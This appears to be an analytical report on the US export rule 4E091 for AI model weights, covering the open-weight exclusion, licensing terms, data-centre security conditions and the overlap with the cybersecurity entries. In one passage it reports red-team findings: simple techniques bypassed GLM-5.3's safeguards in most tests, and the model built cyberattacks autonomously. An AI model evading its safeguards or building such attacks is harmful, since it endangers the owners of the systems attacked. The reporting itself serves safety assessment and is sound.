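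This had already happened when BIS issued the rule. In December 2024, DeepSeek published V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

or about 3 percent of the threshold. A month later, DeepSeek published R1, which it built on V3 with a relatively small amount of further training. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open model with the first closed model to reach the same score, and found that R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out.

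Suppose R1 was the best published model, and a company had a closed model that scored lower but took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The closed model needed no licence under the preamble's test because it was less powerful than R1, but it stayed under control by the test in Note 2 because the company had used more than 35 times as many operations as it would take to match R1.

Before V3, the best open model was arguably Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The company could also argue that the figure should not have dropped below Llama's, because DeepSeek's efficiency was an algorithmic improvement. But BIS issued the rule after V3 came out, and it is not clear that there was an earlier figure to preserve. The argument would not have helped this company anyway, because 3.8 × 10^25 is also below the threshold.

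The wording of Note 2 favours counting training operations, and BIS repeated that wording when it summarised the note elsewhere in the preamble. But the purpose of the exclusion supports comparing how powerful the models are. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a more powerful one was freely available, and that holds however many operations it took to train either model. A careful exporter would have followed the note and asked BIS about any model that failed the note's test but seemed to pass the preamble's.

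Counting operations could also exempt a model that the preamble's test would have kept under control. If the Note 2 figure rose to 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, even if secret training methods made it better than every open model. BIS itself cited closed developers' secret methods as one reason their models were ahead.

### Why BIS left published weights alone

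BIS said that excluding open models was consistent with its general practice, and it cited a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department. President Biden had asked in Executive Order 14110 for advice on powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA collected 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024.

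NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It considered only the marginal risk of open weights, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but weighed this against the benefits of bringing more people into AI research, spreading control of the market beyond a few companies, and letting users run models without sharing their data.

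The agency recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act on them, if necessary by restricting access to models. Among other things, it wanted the government to measure the delay between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and appearing in open ones. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after somebody had developed or released a dangerous model. That is a serious weakness in a policy of waiting, because publication can't be undone.

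BIS added its own findings six months later. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so excluding open models did not immediately weaken security. It judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because the open models had been trained with less computing power. It also decided that "for now" the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. As examples of the benefits, it cited small groups researching model safety or defences against cyberattacks, and small companies building products such as translation software.

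These reasons were sound in January 2025, but they depended on facts that could change, and BIS said the government would keep watching for new risks. They were also hard to reconcile with its case for controlling closed weights. A terrorist group with a published model can remove the safeguards and keep a copy forever, just as it could with a stolen one. The exclusion made sense only while open models were too weak for this to matter much.

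### How far behind open models are in late 2026

Open models trail the best closed models in general ability by about three or four months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) reported an average delay of four months since January on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch had found a delay of about three months in October 2025. In September, Mozilla put the delay at about 4.4 months, using data on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

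In the most recent figures, from 3 December, Raschka found that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it widened because no better open model appeared in the following month. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These comparisons leave out models that companies keep for internal use, so the true gap is probably larger.

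Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap between open and closed models can hide large differences between skills. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

They also tend to be further behind on cyber skill than on general ability. Kimi K3 is the best evidence for this. It came behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall in Moonshot's own tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*. But it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin in a joint test of offensive cyber skills by CAISI and Britain's AISI, The Decoder reported. Some of the contrast may arise because Moonshot chose general tests that favored its model. But Raschka's independent comparison also put Kimi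 K3 just 95 days behind at its release.

In October 2026, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, first among open models on cyber skill. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models in the summer, and its later tests suggest little change. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Mythos, a leading closed model from June, five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

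A steady gap still means that open models are becoming more dangerous. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, an ability Anthropic had first seen in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the researchers' simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that Zhipu's release was careless, but others have found similar abilities. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

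### What the gap would have done to the control

Under the preamble's test, a three-month gap between open and closed models would have left very little under control. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as capable as the best closed model of early September 2026, so a developer would have needed a licence only for models stronger than that. Nearly all models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have been exempt.

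Under Note 2 as written, the result could have been the opposite. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train Kimi K3. A Chinese-language analysis, Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, reports that the model uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. To reach 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have needed around 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. With 40 trillion, the total would be

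6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 2.5 × 10^25

The analysis also infers that Moonshot has several thousand chips equivalent to the H100 generation, but probably cannot deploy Nvidia's newer GB200 systems at scale. Five thousand H100s at 40 percent utilisation would take about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, so a run of that size seems unlikely unless Moonshot had many more chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have taken more computation than its predecessor, and reinforcement learning could add substantially to either total. Even so, the Note 2 figure in late 2026 would probably be below 10^26.

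If so, Note 2 would not have released any weights from control, and the fine-tuning allowance would have stayed at 2.5 × 10^25. Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimated was well above the threshold, came out in February 2025. Closed weights from its training run would still have been on the control list almost two years later, while anyone could download a far better model from Moonshot. BIS had wanted to avoid this because controlling a model that is weaker than a free one burdens its developer without protecting anyone.

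### Models that lead only in cyber skill

The preamble's test would have avoided that result, but BIS measured capability by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, most of which have little to do with hacking. A closed model could therefore score below the best open one overall and still be much better at breaking into computers.

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and a focus on security work. Its general score is slightly below that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it can complete attacks that no open model can. It is less powerful by the preamble's test, so the company can send the weights abroad without a licence under 4E091. Under Note 2 as written, the company could also do this once the figure passed 1.5 × 10^26. BIS's argument that nobody would want to steal such a model fails here, because a hacker would have good reason to prefer it to the free alternative.

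OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may be a real example. AISI named it, along with Mythos Preview, as having made one of the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing. Three months later, Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 outperformed GPT-5.5 in Moonshot's own general evaluations, but in the joint government test, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. If GPT-5.5 was still ahead of Kimi K3 at hacking, a general benchmark score would have released it from the control despite that lead.

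## Who would have needed a licence, and on what terms

The need for a licence to transfer a controlled model's weights depended on where the weights came from, where they were going and, above all, where the company receiving them had its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in November 2026 that it had never enforced the rule, so there are no licensing decisions to clarify the ambiguous parts of its text.

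### Which weights US law reached

Weights that a company trained or kept in the United States were subject to the EAR, whatever the company's nationality. If a Japanese developer trained a model in a rented data centre in Oregon and copied the weights to Osaka, it exported them just as an American developer would have.

BIS created a foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad, in section 734.9(l) of the EAR. The rule applied when a "plant" outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, produced weights described in 4E091. The plant or component also had to be subject to the EAR and fall under one of nine entries for advanced chips and the equipment containing them. The wording comes from controls on factory goods. In effect, BIS treated the data centre as the plant, its chips and servers as the major components, and the weights as the product.

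The chips could be made outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but an older foreign direct product rule already covered many such chips because US technology goes into making them. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended that rule to chips bound for any country. US jurisdiction over a French model therefore depended on US technology being used to make the chips and those chips being used to produce the weights. A developer that trained only on chips made without US technology would have stayed outside the rule. BIS expected few to manage this, since it had found that many foreign developers of advanced models were using chips made with US technology.

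Under a note to the rule, foreign weights stayed within 4E091 after fine-tuning, quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory) or other work after the main training run. BIS explained in the preamble that this applied even if the developer did the later work on unlisted hardware. If a French developer trained a model on Nvidia chips and then fine-tuned it on chips with no US link, the new weights would still have been subject to the EAR.

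BIS did not address the reverse case, in which a developer does most of the training on unlisted chips and only the last stage on listed ones. The rule set no minimum share of training for the listed chips, so a short final stage might have brought the weights under US law.

### The licence requirement

Section 742.6(a)(13) required a licence to export or reexport controlled weights to any destination, including Canada, or to transfer them within a foreign country. BIS gave regional stability as the reason for control. Moving weights between two data centres in Texas needed no licence, because the weights stayed in the United States.

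BIS also placed an anti-terrorism control on the entry. The control applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). It added little for shipments, which already needed a licence, but it could have affected some foreign employees.

### How BIS would have reviewed an application

BIS described its review policy in three different ways. In one passage of the preamble, it applied a presumption of denial to "every license application" for the weights of the most advanced models. On the next page, it applied a presumption of approval to listed allied destinations and a presumption of denial to all others. The regulation, section 742.6(b)(14), sets a presumption of denial for end users that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the listed allied destinations,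 and sets no presumption for anyone else.

The regulation is binding, and it does not support denying every application, since it singles out one group of end users. The second passage is closer, but it sorts applications by destination, while the regulation sorts them by headquarters. The law firm King & Spalding also read the policy this way in *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

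Some cases would have depended on whether BIS looked at the destination of the weights, as in the preamble, or the location of the company's headquarters, as in the regulation. Suppose an Emirati company wanted a copy of the weights for its London office. Under the preamble, BIS would presume approval because the United Kingdom is a listed destination, but under the regulation it would presume denial because the company is based in Abu Dhabi. If a US company wanted to keep its own weights on its own server in China, BIS would presume denial under the preamble, but the regulation sets no presumption. BIS is unlikely to have intended that omission, and it could still have refused the licence without a presumption of denial.

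Two of the rule's cross-references also appear to be wrong. The "every license application" passage cites paragraph (a)(12), but the policy is not there. The foreign direct product rule cites the review policy for chips, which relies partly on country quotas of processing power and covers only the chip entries. BIS presumably meant (b)(14) in both places.

### The exception for companies based in allied destinations

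Most transfers between companies in allied countries would not have required a licence application, because License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), in section 740.27, would have covered them. It was the only licence exception available for controlled weights, but it was broad. The recipient had to be based in a listed allied destination but could hold the weights almost anywhere. The exporter could also be the recipient, for example when a developer copied weights to its own server abroad.

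The exception excluded Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Thompson Hine names 23 embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Cambodia and Nicaragua. A US company could have used the exception for a data centre in Kenya or Vietnam, but not in Cambodia.

The headquarters test was harder to apply to subsidiaries. For weights, the exception required that a company "or" its ultimate parent be based in a listed destination, which could be read to cover a Dublin company with a parent in Abu Dhabi. The preamble rules out that reading by excluding any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered outside the listed destinations, which also fits the review policy better.

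The exception required much less paperwork for weights than for chips. A company receiving chips had to certify, among other things, that it would not rent them out to train 4E091 models for companies based outside the listed destinations. The regulation limits this certification to chips and the equipment containing them, although King & Spalding described it as covering weights too.

The exporter had to ensure that the weights would be stored in a facility meeting certain security conditions. BIS appears to have meant this for copies outside the listed allied destinations, because it described the conditions as a safeguard for places with a heightened risk of diversion. However, the paragraph that authorises exports of weights requires secure storage in Ireland and India alike. A related guideline for data centres and the preamble's summary of the exception do distinguish between listed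 and other destinations, but another passage in the preamble does not. A cautious developer would have met the conditions everywhere abroad or asked BIS.

### What secure storage required

BIS took the conditions from supplement no. 10 to part 748, a set of guidelines for "validated end users". These are companies that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled items, in this case chips for data centres. Three of the guidelines' 19 paragraphs applied to any facility storing weights under the exception, whether or not it was validated. BIS set the compliance date for these three at 15 January 2026, eight months after the date for the rest of the rule.

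#### Paragraph 14: the building and its systems

Paragraph 14 set a baseline for physical and computer security. The facility had to follow a catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, at the level the US government expects of cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data (known as FedRAMP High). An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. BIS also required

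- mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering with hardware and software;
- procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips;
- server areas without windows;
- a guard patrol at all hours, or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

#### Paragraph 15: access to the weights

Paragraph 15 dealt with theft over a network. The company had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, which would have been awkward for a developer renting shared cloud servers. It also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, and limit how fast data could leave.

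If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the interface could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so that the weights occupy 2 × 10^12 bytes. Six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds:

(2 × 10^12) ÷ (1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

That is about 1 megabit a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection. An engineer's general-purpose login to the server would therefore have had to be very slow or be replaced by a much more restricted form of access. A public chatbot would also exceed this rate, since it takes around 320 simultaneous users, each receiving about 400 bytes of text a second. But a chatbot already works through a narrow API, so its developer could have kept serving customers as long as it secured the API against attempts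 to extract the model.

#### Paragraph 18: the staff

Under paragraph 18, the company had to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and run a programme to detect insider threats. It also had to deny unescorted access to people on US sanctions lists and to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for private companies from those places needed extra vetting but were not automatically excluded.

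### Cloud providers and their customers

A foreign company could also obtain weights without importing them, by having a US subsidiary train a model on rented computers in the United States. The weights stay in the country when the cloud provider hands them to the subsidiary, but the subsidiary exports them if it then sends them to its parent abroad.

BIS covered this case in red flag 28, which it added to its "Know Your Customer" guidance on warning signs for exporters. The flag applied when a provider helped to train a 4E091 model for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed allied destinations. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to get one before exporting. A provider that ignored the flag risked liability for aiding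 and abetting a violation.

Red flag 28 did not forbid the training, and a provider would probably have been free to go ahead if the customer credibly answered that the weights would stay in the United States. The provider could not easily have checked this later, but it could at least have recognised a large training run, because it knew how many chips the customer was renting and for how long.

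Chips received abroad under the licence exception came with stricter terms. An Indian company could not have rented such chips in Paris to train a 4E091 model without BIS's permission, because the chips' owner would have certified that it would not allow this. The same company could have rented chips in Oregon through a US subsidiary and would only have had to answer the provider's questions.

### Foreign employees

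American AI companies employ many engineers from abroad, and 4E091 could have required a licence under the deemed-export rule for each one who worked with the weights.

BIS avoided most of this with an exemption in the licence requirement itself. It covered deemed exports, and their equivalent abroad, for "permanent regular employees" of companies that were headquartered, or had an ultimate parent headquartered, in a listed allied destination. In the preamble, BIS described the exemption more loosely as covering persons "employed by" such companies, but the regulation uses a term defined elsewhere in the EAR. A visiting researcher or short-term contractor would have had to meet that definition to be exempt.

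The employee's nationality did not matter for the regional stability requirement. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a US developer in San Francisco would not have needed a licence under it to work with the weights. But paragraph 18 would have barred a former Chinese government employee from unescorted access to the same developer's data centre in India. The exemption lifted only the regional stability requirement, so the anti-terrorism control would apparently still have applied to an Iranian engineer.

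The exemption depended on where the employer was headquartered. If the Indian engineer in California worked for a subsidiary of an Emirati company, the exemption did not apply, and the employer would have needed a licence, which BIS would have reviewed under a presumption of denial.

### Access through the internet

BIS placed no new restrictions on applications and APIs, so no one would have needed a licence under 4E091 for a student in Hanoi to use a controlled model hosted in California, or for a Vietnamese company to build a product on it. A licence would also have been unnecessary if a customer paid the developer to fine-tune a private version, provided the new weights stayed on the developer's servers.

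The guidelines for validated data centres similarly allowed operators to offer access to models through APIs and to rent out computers for running models. BIS added that it would prohibit these services only if it also placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

The existing controls on prohibited recipients and uses still applied. In June 2026, the government went much further for two cyber-capable models, issuing an order that also covered online access and foreign employees.

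### Six transactions

The table assumes a closed model that 4E091 covers, and no prohibited recipient or use.

| Transaction | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A US developer copies weights to its own server in Ireland | No | The developer's US headquarters qualifies it for License Exception AIA. On a literal reading, the server must meet the security conditions. |
| A US developer copies weights to its own server in India | No, if storage is secure | The exception applies if the facility meets paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. Otherwise the developer needs a licence. The preamble presumes denial, but the regulation sets no presumption. |
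| A US developer sells a copy to an Emirati firm | Yes | The firm's headquarters rules out the exception, and BIS presumes denial. |
| A French developer ships weights to Brazil | Depends on the recipient | If listed chips trained the model in France, the foreign direct product rule applies. The developer can use the exception for its own secure facility, but a sale to a Brazilian company needs a licence, with a presumption of denial. |
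| A user in Vietnam sends questions to a model hosted in California | No | The weights do not move, and the rule places no new restriction on online access. |
| An Indian engineer works with the weights at a US developer in California | No, if a permanent regular employee | This is a deemed export to India, but the exemption for employees covers it. |

### Objections to the rule's reach

The French developer in the table would have had good reason to complain. Its staff trained the model in France, yet it would have needed permission from Washington to sell the weights in Brazil because of the chips it used. BIS replied that stolen or misused weights are equally dangerous wherever a company trains them. Without the foreign direct product rule, a developer could also have avoided the control by training on the same chips in another country. This is a reasonable answer to an American company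 looking for a way around the rule, but it is less persuasive for a French company with no other connection to the United States. The rule would also have given such a company a new reason to look for chips free of US technology.

A broader complaint was about the countries left off the list. When the new administration announced the rule's withdrawal, it objected that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to Kharon, which researches sanctions and export-control risks. The list included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, leaving out Poland, Portugal and Austria, among others. It also left out Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had acted to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests, but it did not explain which of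 these criteria Poland had failed to meet.

The rule gave companies in middle-tier countries access to a limited quantity of chips, and a government could raise its country's quota by giving the United States security assurances. The rule offered governments no such route for weights, and a company in Warsaw faced the same presumption of denial as one in Beijing.

BIS could answer that companies in Warsaw lost little, because they could still use the models online. It also valued the delay, because releasing weights in stages would give governments time to understand each generation's risks and develop protections before copies spread worldwide. But BIS had acknowledged in the same document that foreign companies might discover uses that American ones would not, and some of those uses require the weights. For example, a bank that is not allowed to send customer data abroad cannot rely on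 a server in California.

The emphasis on headquarters also produced odd results. A US company could have kept weights in Abu Dhabi without a licence if the building was secure enough, while an Emirati company with an identical building next door would almost certainly have been refused a copy. The best argument for considering headquarters is that security conditions protect weights against thieves and disloyal staff, but do much less if the owner decides to pass the weights on or its government orders it to. This justifies close scrutiny of a foreign owner, but not necessarily a presumption of denial for companies from well over a hundred countries.

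### Objections to its burden

BIS itself later called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said that it would stifle American innovation, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports. In January 2025, BIS had expected the entire rule, including the chip controls, to produce only 800 additional submissions. It estimated about half an hour for a licence application and an hour and a half for a submission under a licence exception. Even if every submission took the longer time, the total would be

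800 × 1.5 = 1,200 hours

That is less than one person's working year for the whole industry. But the figure covers only the time spent on forms, not the cost of bringing a foreign data centre up to the required standard, hiring assessors and guards, vetting staff and moving weights onto dedicated machines. For a small developer that wanted one server in India, these costs could have been decisive.

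Defenders of the rule could point out that few small developers would have held controlled weights, and that a company able to pay for 10^26 operations can usually afford a guarded building. Developers of valuable models also have reasons of their own to protect them. Much of the rule's complexity was in the chip controls. Most transfers of weights by a US developer to its own foreign data centres would not have needed an application.

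The criticism that the rule was complex is harder to answer. A developer reading it in January 2025 would have found three versions of the review policy, a storage condition that could be read two ways, and cross-references to the wrong paragraphs. BIS had invited comments until 15 May, the day compliance was due, and could have corrected these mistakes. Until it did, companies would have had to pay lawyers or ask BIS about fairly ordinary transfers.

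A constitutional objection could have been more serious than cost or complexity. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. BIS had avoided the hardest case by leaving publication unrestricted, and it stated that none of the data-centre guidelines prevented a company from intentionally publishing its weights. A challenger would therefore have had to argue that sending a private copy to a foreign customer was protected speech, which is harder to defend than a right to publish.

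## How the cybersecurity entries would have applied to the same model

A model that can break into computers might also have fallen under the cybersecurity entries, an older set of controls that has been on the Commerce Control List since March 2022. These entries cover tools that create, control or deliver hacking software, and systems that monitor traffic on national networks. They depend on what an item was built to do, not on training compute. BIS completed them six months before the release of ChatGPT, so applying them to an AI model takes some interpretation.

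### Where the entries came from

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a first version of the cybersecurity entries in 2013. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed adopting that version in the United States. The proposal covered equipment for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, which is roughly software that breaks into a computer without being noticed.

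BIS received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register (2021), many commenters said that the entries were far too broad, that they would require licences for legitimate security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. The United States went back to its Wassenaar partners, who agreed on a narrower text in December 2017. The new text used the phrase "command and control" to focus on tools that people can use maliciously, and added exclusions for reporting vulnerabilities, responding to attacks and updating software. BIS adopted this version in October 2021 and revised it in May 2022.

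BIS expected the new controls to be narrow in practice. It estimated that they would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year, only 50 of them involving the new entries for intrusion tools and technology.

### What the entries cover

Software has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. The law firm Goodwin (2021) gives antivirus software as an example of a monitoring tool and sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, as an example of a countermeasure. Second, the software must either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution path so that the program runs instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and digital rights management software, according to another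 law firm, WSGR.

A program that evades a company's antivirus software and copies the company's files would meet both conditions. A scanner that lists out-of-date programs on a network would not, because it neither hides nor breaks in.

The main entries are

- 4A005, for systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software;
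- 4D004, for software that does the same;
- 4E001.c, for technology to develop intrusion software;
- 4E001.a, which covers technology for much of the computer category, including technology to develop, produce or use items in 4A005 and 4D004;
- 5A001.j, for systems that carry out surveillance on large internet networks.

The list does not include intrusion software itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that 4D004 does not cover an unpublished exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. BIS classifies such code as EAR99. If a program hides on a victim's computer and also generates or controls other intrusion software, BIS still treats it as intrusion software, so 4D004 does not cover it either. However, unpublished knowledge of how to develop an exploit can be technology under 4E001.c.

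The surveillance entry, 5A001.j, is even more specific. It covers only systems that analyse, extract and index the content of traffic on a network that carries data for a whole city or country. The maker must also have designed the system to search for particular people, using details such as names or email addresses, and to map their relationships. The entry excludes firewalls and systems that can handle only a campus or a neighbourhood. An AI model could help analyse intercepted messages, but it does not tap a network, so 5A001.j would not cover a model on its own. If a company adapted a model specifically for such a system, the related software entry, 5D001, might cover it.

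### License Exception ACE

On paper, the intrusion entries apply almost everywhere. Exporters need a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception is available, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. But BIS created a broad exception at the same time, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), so that the controls would not hold up legitimate security work. The current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, permits exports of the cybersecurity items it lists unless one of four restrictions applies:

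- The destination is under a US embargo or on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, as Cuba and Iran are.
- The recipient is a "government end user" of a country in Country Group D, which BIS uses for several kinds of security concern. The group includes China, but also Israel and Taiwan.
- The recipient is a private party in a country that BIS lists for national security concerns or an arms embargo, such as China.
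- The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to compromise an information system without its owner's permission.

The term "government end user" covers ministries, government research institutes, airlines and power companies in which a government holds at least 25 percent of the voting shares, and anyone acting on a government's behalf. In comments on the 2021 rule, one company warned that exporters would have to check a researcher's government ties before talking to them, which would discourage cross-border cooperation. BIS kept the restriction, replying in the Federal Register (2022) that governments of concern could otherwise obtain the tools through other people.

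The restriction on private parties has large exceptions. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies can receive intrusion tools even in China. The restriction also does not apply to deemed exports, so a US security company can let a Chinese engineer in California work on its tools without a licence, unless the engineer is acting for a government in Group D.

### How the entries treat defenders

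People who defend computers need to share information about attacks, often quickly and across borders, so BIS made special provision for two activities. "Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying a vulnerability, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

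For technology, a note to 4E001 excludes these activities from the control, whoever the recipient is. If a researcher in Texas discovers a flaw in a Chinese company's router and writes an unpublished explanation of how to exploit it, the researcher can send the explanation to the company without a licence under 4E001, even if the Chinese government owns the company.

The provision for tools is narrower. If the researcher also wants to send a program that delivers the exploit, ACE allows it for vulnerability disclosure when the manufacturer is private, but the researcher needs a licence if the manufacturer counts as a government end user. ACE makes limited exceptions for the governments of Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, which are in Group D but are also close partners. For example, their national incident response teams can receive tools to deal with an attack.

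Several commenters wanted BIS to extend these definitions to the routine sharing of exploits and to work that prevents attacks. BIS declined, saying that much of the activity they described was not subject to the control anyway. This could matter if a developer wants to give a foreign software company an AI model to search its own products for unknown flaws. That use is clearly defensive, and the word "identifying" in the definition of vulnerability disclosure may cover it. But the definition refers to resolving "the vulnerability", which suggests a particular flaw rather than a general search, and BIS's refusal to add preventive work makes it risky to rely on the broader reading.

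### The two sets side by side

| | ECCN 4E091 | Cybersecurity entries |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers control | 10^26 or more training operations | What someone designed or modified the item to do, or what the technology is for |
| Reason for control | Regional stability and anti-terrorism | National security and anti-terrorism |
| Where an exporter needs a licence | Every foreign destination | For intrusion items, everywhere except Canada |
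| Main exception | License Exception AIA, for companies based in listed allied destinations | License Exception ACE, for most private recipients and many governments |
| Sale to a private company in Poland | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | No licence under ACE |
| Sale to a bank in China | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | No licence for intrusion items under ACE |
| Published material | Excluded, along with models that add limited training to published weights | Excluded, with no allowance for unpublished modifications |
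| Defensive work | No special provision | Technology is free of control for disclosure and incident response, and ACE covers some tools |
| Harmful use | General controls on prohibited uses | The same controls, and no ACE if the exporter has reason to expect unauthorised use |

A company in Warsaw that wanted the weights of a large model for customer service would have faced a presumption of denial. But a seller would not have had to apply for a license to sell the same company a toolkit that delivers intrusion software, as long as the seller had no reason to expect misuse.

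There were some reasons to control a large model more strictly than a penetration-testing toolkit. The toolkit has an obvious lawful use, because security teams use it to attack their own networks with permission, and comparable products were already available around the world. BIS also believed that a leaked model could help with biological weapons as well as hacking. But cyber risk alone makes it hard to explain why a large model with no particular hacking ability should have faced a stricter control than a product built for hacking.

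The cybersecurity entries separate good uses from bad ones better than a count of training operations does, because License Exception ACE depends partly on what the exporter knows about the recipient's plans. They are also harder to apply, because the exporter has to judge whether a customer will attack only the networks it has permission to attack.

### When an item fits two entries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774* sets out an order of review for items that might fit more than one entry. An exporter first checks the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers. If that list describes the item, the State Department's rules apply and the exporter can ignore the Commerce Control List. Otherwise, the exporter chooses a category on the Commerce Control List and then a product group. Entries for military and spacecraft items take priority over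 the rest. If none of those fits, the exporter works through the product group from the beginning, looking for an entry that describes the item.

An exporter classifying model weights under the technology group of the computer category would have reached 4E001 before 4E091. An exporter who concluded that the weights were technology for developing intrusion software could have stopped at 4E001.c and claimed License Exception ACE. The Polish company would then have received the weights without a licence.

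BIS would almost certainly have rejected this. The heading of 4E091 names the parameters of AI models, while 4E001.c covers them only if read generously, and the worldwide licence requirement would have meant little if models capable of hacking had been exempt from it. BIS had also set a precedent when it introduced the cybersecurity entries, by saying that an item that also met the older controls on covert listening devices would be subject to the most restrictive licensing requirements.

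However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that statement about listening devices and did not write a similar one for weights. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS entered "N/A" in the part of 4E091 where an entry usually lists related controls. A careful exporter would have applied the stricter entry or asked BIS for a classification.

Developers could not have used License Exception ACE to export weights classified under 4E091, because the exception covers only the entries it lists, and 4E091 was never one of them. For example, a US developer could not have used it to send controlled weights to a foreign incident response team, even during an attack.

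The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did settle the overlap between the cybersecurity and encryption entries. Many hacking tools encrypt their communications, and some are designed to break encryption. Under a BIS flowchart for exporters, an item that the encryption entries describe is not a cybersecurity item. The encryption entries have their own licence exception, ENC. In 2022, BIS realised that a company could add encryption to a hacking tool to escape the limit on harmful use in licence exception ACE, so it added the same limit to ENC for code-breaking items, network penetration tools and automated tools for analysing vulnerabilities.

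The AI Diffusion Rule refers several times to one of the cybersecurity entries, 4A005.z, but those references have no bearing on model weights. 4A005.z covers intrusion equipment that also contains advanced chips, such as a server with powerful AI processors that was built to deliver intrusion software. The rule mentions this entry because BIS was tightening the chip controls wherever such chips appeared on the control list.

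### Whether a general model can be a hacking tool

It is unclear whether the cybersecurity entries cover a general model that is also good at writing exploits. None of the 34 questions in BIS's FAQs concerns AI. The answer depends largely on the words "specially designed" in 4D004, which the EAR define in two stages. The first stage, informally called the "catch", covers software whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function in the entry. The second stage, the "release", excludes such software for certain reasons, one of which is that the developer made it as general-purpose software.

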